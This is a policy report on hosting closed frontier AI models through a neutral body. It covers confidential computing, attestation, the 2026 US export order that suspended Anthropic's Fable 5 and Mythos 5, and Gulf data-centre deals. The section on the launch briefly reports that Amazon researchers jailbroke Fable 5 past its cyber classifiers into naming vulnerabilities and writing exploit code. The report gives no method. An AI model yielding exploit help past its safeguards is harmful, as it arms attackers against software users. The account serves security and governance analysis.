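# Shared hosting of frontier AI models by a neutral body: technical and institutional requirements

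## What a shared inference host is and whom it must satisfy

A shared inference host is an organisation that runs trained AI models on its own machines for several users. Inference means running a trained model to answer a request. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights secret, which makes the model closed, and sell access to it as a service. The leading American models are closed, and either their developers or large cloud companies under contract run them. A neutral host would run models for several users or countries on agreed terms, and neither the developer nor any single government would control it.

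Hosted access to a model comes with updates and the provider's own controls, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release. Open weights let the adopter decide where the data is kept and when the version changes, but the adopter then has to deploy and maintain the model.

### One request and who can interfere with it

Suppose an official in a health ministry asks a closed model to summarise a confidential report on a disease outbreak. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the servers such a request passes through. The official's computer encrypts the prompt and sends it over the network. An API server, which receives requests to the service, decrypts the prompt and splits it into tokens, the fragments of text that a model works on. It then passes the tokens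 to an inference server, which holds the model's weights and computes the answer on specialised chips called accelerators. The answer goes back the same way.

The official also does not see the storage that holds the model weights, or the control plane. The control plane is the set of administration interfaces that operators can use to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure services (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, *Confidential Inference Systems*, 2025).

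The table follows the official's request through a service where one host runs every server and takes no special precautions beyond encrypting network traffic and stored weights.

| Point on the route | Who can read the prompt | Who can copy the weights | Who can change the model | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official's computer | The ministry | Nobody | Nobody | The ministry, for itself only |
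| Network | Nobody, while the encryption holds | Nobody | Nobody | Network operators |
| API server | The host's administrators | Nobody, since the weights are elsewhere | Administrators, by sending the request to another model | Administrators |
| Inference server | Administrators | Administrators | Administrators | Administrators |
| Weight storage | Nobody, unless the host logs prompts there | Whoever also holds the decryption key | Whoever can replace the file | Whoever can delete the file or withhold the key |
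| Control plane | Administrators, by reconfiguring the servers | Administrators, by duplicating a running machine | Administrators | Administrators |

The inference server's administrators hold all four powers, so a government that can give them orders can use those powers too.

### The developer, the user, the host and the governments

Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic describe three parties to every inference computation. The developer wants to keep the weights and the model's architecture secret without having to trust the other two parties. It also wants to confirm that only a program it has authorised handles the weights. The user wants the same secrecy for prompts and answers, and benefits from a way to check that the program receiving them is the model's inference system and keeps no copies. The host wants to be able to assure both that it cannot see what it is processing.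 Being unable to see the data also helps the host, because it has less to hand over when somebody demands its customers' data.

A cloud company may rent bare machines to a developer, who builds the service on them, or it may sell access to the model itself, as Amazon does with Bedrock. In the second case, the user may never deal directly with the developer.

The developer, the host's machines and the user each fall under some state's jurisdiction. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, borrow two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for what a state can do when a network that others depend on runs through its territory. The state can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch the traffic (the panopticon effect). With a hosted model, it could order the host to stop serving the model or gain access to the prompts.

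In June 2026, a United States export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who used those models through cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on the developer. Moving the machines to a different host therefore does not by itself prevent the developer's government from cutting off access.

The developer's government wants to be able to restrict access to keep dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, away from adversaries. The user's government wants access that nobody can revoke at short notice, and it may also want the legal power to audit the systems its ministries rely on.

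### Confidential computing, measurement and attestation

Encryption at rest scrambles a stored file so that a thief without the key can't read it. Encryption in transit does the same for data crossing a network. Neither protects the official's prompt on the inference server, because the chips there need both the prompt and the weights in readable form to carry out the model's multiplications.

Mathematical ways around this exist but remain too slow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, too immature for inference at this scale. Secure multi-party computation lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The best such system for language models described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven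 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Confidential computing relies on hardware and adds less overhead. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines the method as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment, which is a part of a processor designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter its memory. The definition requires some assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data inside, or change the code. Outsiders here include the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the building.

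The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the mechanism in three steps. The processor fetches encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the running program. The program works on the data inside the TEE. The processor encrypts the result before returning it to memory.

The user still needs to know that a TEE is really there and what is running in it. That requires a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of software or data. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 turns a file containing only the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalized, the string begins 185f8db3. Similarly, if one number among the hundreds of billions in a file of weights is changed, the file's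 hash no longer matches the approved value.

An attestation is a statement of such measurements, signed by the hardware. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's example, the user's software first sends a fresh challenge to the remote machine. The hardware gathers its measurements and signs them with the challenge, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The user's software then checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It also checks that the statement includes its own challenge, since otherwise the host could replay an old statement from before a change.

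The official's computer can then encrypt the prompt so that only the attested TEE can decrypt it. The developer can apply the same test before a key-release service releases the key that decrypts the weights.

### Four things "trusted" can mean

A host that calls itself trusted may be promising that the weights stay secret, that the prompts stay secret, that responses come from the stated model, or that the service stays available. People often treat these as a single promise, but a host can keep one while breaking another.

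Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping weights secret and keeping prompts secret as independent goals with separate designs. If the host decrypts prompts at its own front end and forwards them to the TEE, the developer's weights are safe, but the host can read everything the official writes. Only encryption that runs from the official's computer into the TEE protects the prompt from the host.

The promise to run the stated model is harder for users to check from the answers. Allen and colleagues imagine a user who asks a chatbot about a shadow of the wrong colour. The chatbot diagnoses a fatal disease and demands payment in cryptocurrency. The user cannot tell whether the model has gone wrong or an attacker has replaced it. Users might never notice a less obvious substitution, such as a cheaper model served under the name of an expensive one.

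Attestation addresses this if the measurements cover the model's weights as well as the program that loads them. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the program inside the TEE is a generic loader that can run many different models, so the weights must be measured separately to identify the model. A matching hash of the weights confirms which model is running but does not establish whether that model is good.

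Confidential computing helps with these three promises, but only partly. ANSSI concludes that it is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and notes that chip vendors do not commit to resisting physical attacks. Allen and colleagues add that users cannot rule out a manufacturer colluding with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake TEE. Both objections matter more for a host that serves rival states than for an ordinary cloud customer.

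Experts in the field regard confidential computing for AI as unfinished work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, ranks putting it in place for weights, code and data fourth among the most important tasks in AI security. Some of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in the ranking because they work for the company formerly called Pattern Labs, which sells security services to AI developers.

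Confidential computing does not attempt to guarantee availability. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists attacks on availability as outside what current hardware-based TEEs address. In *Confidential Computing*, Bertani compares TDX, SEV, CCA and PEF, and denial of service against the protected machine is out of scope for all four. Three of them, however, do guard the host's own control software against denial of service.

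The host can cut off the service without breaking any guarantee about secrecy or integrity, because it supplies the electricity, the processor time and the network. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the program in the TEE can reach the outside world only through a tunnel that the host's software operates. If the host closes the tunnel or cuts the power, no secret leaks and no measurement changes, but the official gets no answer.

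Confidential computing adds a way to stop the service, since whoever controls the key to the weights can withhold it the next time a machine starts. It also does not protect against physical destruction. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, recounts how strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 interrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting.

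Availability has to come from other sources, such as contracts, law, and spare machines under separate control. Blockchains stay available by having many independent computers repeat every calculation, but Allen and colleagues explain that this repetition makes heavy computation too expensive. Blockchain records are also public by default.

It is also politically difficult to agree on whether anyone should be able to switch the model off. The developer, the user and the host can all agree to keep weights and prompts secret, but the developer's government may insist on the power to shut the model down, and so may a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its own model. A neutral host would need rules about who may stop the service and on what grounds.

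### Neutral, vendor-run and national hosting

In vendor-run hosting, the developer runs the model itself or contracts a commercial cloud to do so. In national hosting, the machines are on one state's territory, under that state's control or a special agreement with it. In neutral hosting, several users or countries share the host on agreed terms, and neither the developer nor any single government controls it. Hosting is therefore not neutral if the developer runs the data centre, even in a neutral country, or if one ministry can direct the nonprofit that runs it.

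The closest existing product to a closed model outside its developer's reach is on-site hosting of Google's Gemini models. Sambi (2026), a Google vice-president, announced in April that Google Distributed Cloud would bring these closed models to customers' data centres. One version is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies. According to Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud*, the customer or a third party of its choosing can operate this version indefinitely, and Google cannot shut it down remotely. This description of the product relies on Google's own statements.

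Under those terms, a neutral body could in principle be the chosen third party. It would still depend on Google for new models and replacement hardware, both of which remain subject to United States law.

NATO comes closer to shared control. Google Cloud (2025) announced that NATO's communications agency had bought the disconnected system for a training and analysis centre. But a military alliance is not neutral, and buying the platform does not by itself mean that Gemini runs on it. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility offers worldwide access over the web, but the models it offers are open ones, including the Swiss model Apertus.

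A short search of public sources up to 6 December 2026 found no neutral body that hosts a closed frontier model. The search did not cover the United Nations' own computing centre and would have missed an unannounced arrangement.

Recent proposals for international cooperation mostly have aims other than shared hosting. Stauffacher lists three routes to wider access: adapting open models, pooling computing power by region, and funding open models as public goods. Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies jointly train their own frontier models. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 countries suggested exploring a new international institution. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that this institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

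Open models may make a neutral host for closed ones unnecessary for much everyday work. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects that some countries will still want assured access to frontier AI for a few specialised capabilities. Cyber defence is a plausible example. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests, reported by British and American government testers in July 2026, in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 gained full control of the target program in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same help. Woodward and Rogoyski also say the gap is narrowing.

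## Vendor-run hosting: the US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic sold its Fable 5 model both directly and through cloud companies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's own apps and platform, Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Each of the three cloud companies offers models from several developers under one account and one bill. Amazon does this through Bedrock, Google through Vertex AI, and Microsoft through Foundry, which is part of Azure.

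### Who can reach the weights

The companies behind the same storefront can divide the work in several ways, and how they divide it determines who can access the weights. The table simplifies these arrangements and does not describe any company's actual contract. It assumes that no trusted execution environment hides the weights from the people who run the machines.

| Arrangement | Who runs the inference servers | Who can reach readable weights |
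|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | The developer | The developer's administrators |
| Developer's service on rented machines | The developer, on the cloud's hardware | The developer's administrators, and cloud staff who control the underlying machines |
| The cloud's own model service | The cloud | The cloud's administrators, and the developer only if the contract lets it in |
| Resale | The developer, while the cloud forwards requests and sends the bill | The developer's administrators |

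A customer usually cannot tell from outside which row applies. Anthropic's posts on Fable 5 name the clouds but do not explain who can access the weights there.

Weights can also spread to several companies. When OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models that same month, 20 partners got access through Bedrock, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI also promised a version running on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras. In all four arrangements, the developer can still withdraw the model.

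### The launch and the directive

Anthropic first shared a model called Mythos in April 2026, with a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was too good at finding software flaws to be distributed more widely. By early June, about 200 firms had access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic then extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

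On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

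On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

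The government and the company gave different reasons for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which drew on a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics, and understood the trigger to be the jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The accounts are compatible, since Lutnick could have feared that those users would exploit the jailbreak without mentioning it in the letter.

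Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered, for example, a French engineer at a Texas company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that companies might have to control internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model on someone's behalf.

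Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* suggests instead that the administration wanted the model shut off for Americans too, and that export controls were the easiest way to do it. This is an inference from early press reports, but Lutnick's letter points to foreign users as the target.

A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026). About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the export controls (Fortune, 2026). They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were advancing.

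Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the material in Amazon's report. All of them, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the shutdown did little to keep this capability from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only the one reported technique.

### The return and its conditions

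Mythos 5 became available again first. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in a letter of 26 June for a list of organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The State of AI, citing Reuters, put the list at more than 100 companies and institutions, which Anthropic described as American organisations. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

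The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible" but gave no fixed date.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

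The public record does not show which of these steps the government required. When Mythos 5 partly returned, Wingrove and Metz wrote that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick noted in the letter of 26 June a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases but did not elaborate.

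Access also remained conditional. In July, Quartz (2026) still described Mythos 5 as restricted, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access when it saw fit.

### GPT-5.6 and pressure without an order

OpenAI faced a less formal restriction. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said that it did so at the government's request, but that the process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

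Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, then examined the models further. OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release them publicly two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that no permission was required or granted. The official cited President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which bars mandatory federal licensing of AI models before release.

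Winter-Levy nevertheless describes the government as having barred the public release. For a neutral host, such a request is in some ways harder to plan for than an export order. The host's rules could specify what happens when a government issues a legal order, but they would be less useful if the developer talked with US officials and then decided not to deliver the model yet.

### Reactions at the G7 and NATO summits

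The shutdown came just before the G7 summit at Evian. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney cited it as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI. At the summit, leaders met President Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other company heads. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting was inconclusive. The paper describes the European effort as an attempt to join a conversation between the White House and one company.

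Before the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described allies as frustrated by the swings between wider access and export controls. Washington had initially allowed only a few countries, including Britain, to evaluate Mythos. Stanciuc expected the dispute to barely come up in the official proceedings.

Allies outside the summits wanted a say in the restrictions. A European Commission spokesperson told Axios that the EU hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos and would not negotiate over its own laws. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted strategic partners included so that they could apply similar standards rather than have them imposed. Such joint rules would matter more to a neutral host than whether service was restored in any single case.

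According to RUSI, Microsoft had earlier promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. That promise has value, but a lawsuit does not by itself keep a model running while the court considers the case. The promise also binds only Microsoft, not the developer whose model Microsoft sells.

### Three risks for countries that import AI

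In February 2026, four months before the order, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, set out three risks for countries that import AI. Leicht was writing for middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that lack the money, chips, energy and talent to build frontier models alone.

An importer may face rising prices or receive weaker versions of a model. Leicht compares this to dealing with a predatory software company and recommends competition as the remedy. Countries should avoid data-centre deals that tie them to one developer and build their applications so that one model can replace another.

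Supply may also tighten, because every answer uses computing power that the exporter could devote to training or to its own domestic customers. An importing country cannot stockpile answers as it can oil. Leicht recommends buying inference from several providers in several places. Having enough computing power at home would protect the importing country more, but it would also cost more.

The most serious risk is a complete cut-off. Leicht thought this would badly damage the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business, and that an importer could not avoid the risk entirely. For protection, Leicht proposed combining secure domestic data centres for national-security work, suitable contracts with developers, and a somewhat weaker fallback model from a close ally. Leicht suggested that European countries could share the French developer Mistral for this purpose.

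Leicht proposes that countries seek better terms through "compute for access". Under these government-backed agreements, a country hosts data centres for American companies in return for negotiated access to their models, for its government and, on agreed conditions, for its businesses. Leicht considers ordinary subscriptions inadequate because their terms are hard to enforce and developers change them often.

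The events of June 2026 tested parts of this advice. Customers who could switch models still had Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. Buying the same model from several clouds did not help, because the order applied to the developer regardless of which cloud hosted the model. Switching to another American developer gave only partial protection, since OpenAI limited access to its newest models two weeks later. A fallback model from an allied country would have been weaker, but neither restriction would have applied to it.

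Leicht later became more ambitious. In his introduction to an interview, Tom Reed reports that Leicht now wants allied democracies to build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the idea that such bargains give Europe leverage. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues against a later proposal by Leicht, in which American laboratories would supply models and European manufacturers would contribute industrial data and expertise. Leicht argues that both sides would keep to the bargain because each would need the other. Caffarra replies that the important issue is who controls the combined system once a factory depends on an American model running on American computers. She argues that Europe's dependence on foreign clouds would then extend into its factories, and most of the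 profit would go abroad.

Caffarra proposes that Europe build its own computing and software, which would take time and start from a small base. Dubach's *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* cites figures showing that the United States held 74.5% of measured global GPU-cluster performance and the European Union 4.8%. The June case partly supports Caffarra's argument about bargaining power, because the published accounts of how access returned describe talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and none credits pressure from an importing country. The case does not show that a country with a formal access agreement would have fared equally badly.

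Caffarra's objection would also apply to neutral hosting, but less strongly. Shared control of the machines could stop a cloud company from raising prices or favouring its own products, but users would still depend on an American developer for the next model.

### Would a neutral host have kept the service running?

Suppose that on 12 June an international body in Geneva had been running Fable 5 for ministries in thirty countries, on its own machines and with Anthropic's agreement.

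**Export law.** Semafor reported that the licence terms in the letter of 26 June covered exports, reexports and in-country transfers of the model. A reexport moves a controlled item from one foreign country to another, for example if the Geneva body sent the weights to a backup site in Nairobi. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or purpose within one foreign country, for example if the Geneva body gave the weights to another Swiss operator.

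It is less clear when answering a request counts as exporting the model. The directive nevertheless covered access itself, and Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check requests sent through APIs, managed services and secondary platforms. The firm knew of no earlier US export control on a particular frontier model. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, also treats the controls as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic complied at once, so the episode offers little guidance on how far the law reaches.

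A host in Geneva would still have been subject to the order, which covered destinations worldwide. The United States could also put pressure on the host through its hardware. Dubach explains that the US Foreign Direct Product Rule can restrict foreign-made products that use specified American technology. A host that defied Washington might then be unable to replace its chips.

Most of the Geneva body's employees would be foreign nationals under the order. Lutnick's later letter had to exempt foreign staff explicitly, even at approved organisations. Confidential computing could keep administrators from seeing the weights, but the ministries would still be using the model, which the directive covered.

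To obey the order, Anthropic would have had to withdraw whatever support it controlled. The result depends on who holds the weights and the decryption key.

| How the Geneva body gets the model | Likely result after the directive |
|---|---|
| It forwards requests to Anthropic's servers | The service stops at once |
| It stores encrypted weights, and Anthropic controls the key | Running machines could continue until a restart, but Anthropic would probably have to demand that they stop |
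| It holds both the weights and the key | The service could continue physically, with a serious risk of breaking American law and the contract, and without updates |
| It holds both, and the United States has granted a licence with a notice period | The service continues lawfully until the notice period ends |

In the illustration, neutrality alone would probably not have kept the service running lawfully. The advance licence would have, but Washington would have had to agree to limit its own power before any crisis. The list in the letter of 26 June is a partial precedent. It shows that the Commerce Department can approve named organisations together with their foreign staff, but it offered no notice period, and Anthropic described the organisations restored under it as American.

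Under the third arrangement, a host that kept running Fable 5 against the order would probably never receive another American model. Its copy would also lack the safeguards Anthropic wrote later, so the ministries would be using an ageing model with a known weakness. The arrangement might still appeal to a host that cared most about continuity.

A neutral host could help more if a future order were narrower. Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check who was a foreign national. The Geneva body would know which ministry sent each request. Under the June order, that knowledge would have helped only American users. But if an order named certain countries or military users, the host could exclude them and keep serving the rest. Silicon Continent expects American restrictions to become narrower as the rules mature.

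### The case for leaving hosting with the developer

The strongest practical argument for vendor-run hosting is that one operator can fix a safeguard for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier within eighteen days of the order and could apply it to every user when service resumed. It also set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. With a dozen independent hosts, each would have to install the new classifier, and attackers could look for one that had not yet done so. If users checked attestations, each host would also need approval for the new software.

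Detecting misuse is easier when one organisation sees a customer's activity over time. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attacks, even though this hurt its relations with customers. OpenAI says it reviews related conversations on a flagged account to distinguish persistent attackers from legitimate security researchers. If an attacker spread requests across several hosts, each host would see only part of the pattern. A host that could not read prompts would need other ways to detect misuse. OpenAI says it is working with business customers on privacy-preserving detection and on controls that customers run themselves, so developers may accept sharing some of this work.

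Vendor-run hosting can also mean fewer copies of the weights. Each extra site adds administrators a spy could bribe and machines a thief could attack. This argument is weaker if the model already runs on several companies' machines, in which case the security of one more host should be compared with that of the clouds the developer already uses.

Having a single responsible company also makes it easier to know whom to contact when something goes wrong. The Commerce Department could negotiate better safeguards with Anthropic alone, and customers had one source of information about the shutdown. But because one company ran the service, one letter could end it worldwide. RUSI warns that a government can more easily shape the products of developers who negotiate with it separately and without shared standards.

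Most of the evidence for vendor control comes from the developers, including the 99% figure for the new classifier. Anthropic says government testers examined its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Yet researchers at Amazon found the weakness that led to the order. A neutral host with its own security staff could provide the same outside scrutiny, but it would need an agreement on whom to tell about flaws and how quickly.

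## National hosting: frontier data centres in the Gulf and the American AI export programme

A government worried about a foreign shutdown can try to have data centres built on its own soil. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have the money, land and electricity to try this on a large scale. Their agreements with Washington resemble Leicht's "compute for access", but so far the public terms mostly cover chips rather than access to models.

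### What the Gulf states have agreed

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the UAE unveiled a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five nuclear power plants. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 will build the campus and several American companies will help operate it. Only large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers may use the computing power. The two governments also promised to tighten checks on who the customers are.

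G42 is close to the Emirati state. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, controls the company, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The first phase in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. G42's subsidiary Khazna has finished the two buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts, and commissioning is beginning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

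A US rule of July 2026, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three groups in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

- government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and a related company, Core42
- certain American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, as reported by Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military*

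G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 2027 to keep this status. The rule's introduction gives the date as 6 April and requires them to apply for approval if they miss it. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) quotes a deadline of 10 April, after which eligibility expires. Becoming American would bring the UAE's national AI company more directly under American law, and an order like the one of June 2026 could then be addressed to the host as well as the developer.

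Other companies in the UAE can ask the Commerce Department for the same approval, which it grants case by case. A neutral host in Abu Dhabi would probably have to ask for it too.

Chip ownership can therefore differ between halls of the campus. These terms restrict who may receive or use the chips, but they do not specify which models may run on them. The developer of a closed model still owns its weights, whoever owns the chips.

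Under a later deal with Qatar, the United States will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and the department will monitor compliance. The department says its earlier deals in the region are similarly strict.

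Saudi Arabia also reached an agreement with President Trump in May 2025. The state's Public Investment Fund backs Humain, the country's main AI company. Humain plans to build more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the newspaper الاقتصادية (2026), in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*. Freifeld notes that Saudi Arabia, unlike the UAE, is not in the group of countries that American export rules favour most.

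### The export programme and OpenAI's country deals

The American AI Exports Program extends this approach to other countries. It is now called American SI Exports, because US agencies have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents. Consortia of companies offer foreign buyers a full package, from hardware and models to security and applications. The Commerce Department's National SI Center is meant to be the main gateway for these exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026).

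The programme opened in April 2026 and had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as officials expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November the department selected the first 33 consortia. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign governments from a "menu". These packages get priority in talks between governments, faster export reviews and referrals for federal financing. A second phase, which accepts applications from 30 November, supports single deals that do not include the full package.

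These benefits mainly help the seller. None of them obliges a developer to keep a model available or the Commerce Department to give notice before restricting it. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) criticises the programme for approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. A guarantee of continued access would add something that companies can't offer alone.

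OpenAI makes its own agreements with governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme, whose first project was Stargate UAE. By November 2026 the company had signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of AI in public services. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The UAE might thus become OpenAI's host, customer and investor at once, which would give it some influence over the company.

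| Arrangement | What the public terms offer | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| UAE chip rule | Advanced chips without a licence for listed organisations | The Commerce Department |
| Qatar deal | Authorisation for up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | The Commerce Department |
| Export programme | Faster reviews, diplomatic help and financing referrals | The Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi | Cooperation on energy, investment and public services | The parties, while a US order could block delivery |

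The first three do not guarantee any particular model. A contract with OpenAI could do so, but it would not bind the Commerce Department.

Export permissions can also change quickly. The UAE rule took effect four days before its formal publication, and American law exempts such rules from advance public comment. In November the department tightened export controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. If a data centre starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator may need the licence.

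The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Lutnick sees a raised risk of diversion (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American companies operating there are exempt if they file reports. In Brazil, for example, a national host now needs a licence for chips that an American cloud company operating there can import without one. A neutral host using American chips would face limits on which customers it could serve, wherever it was based.

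### Can confidential computing calm fears of American control?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a technical answer to such worries in April 2026. Its *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes foreign governments' fears that American law might give officials access to data that American companies hold abroad, and that those companies might have "kill switches".

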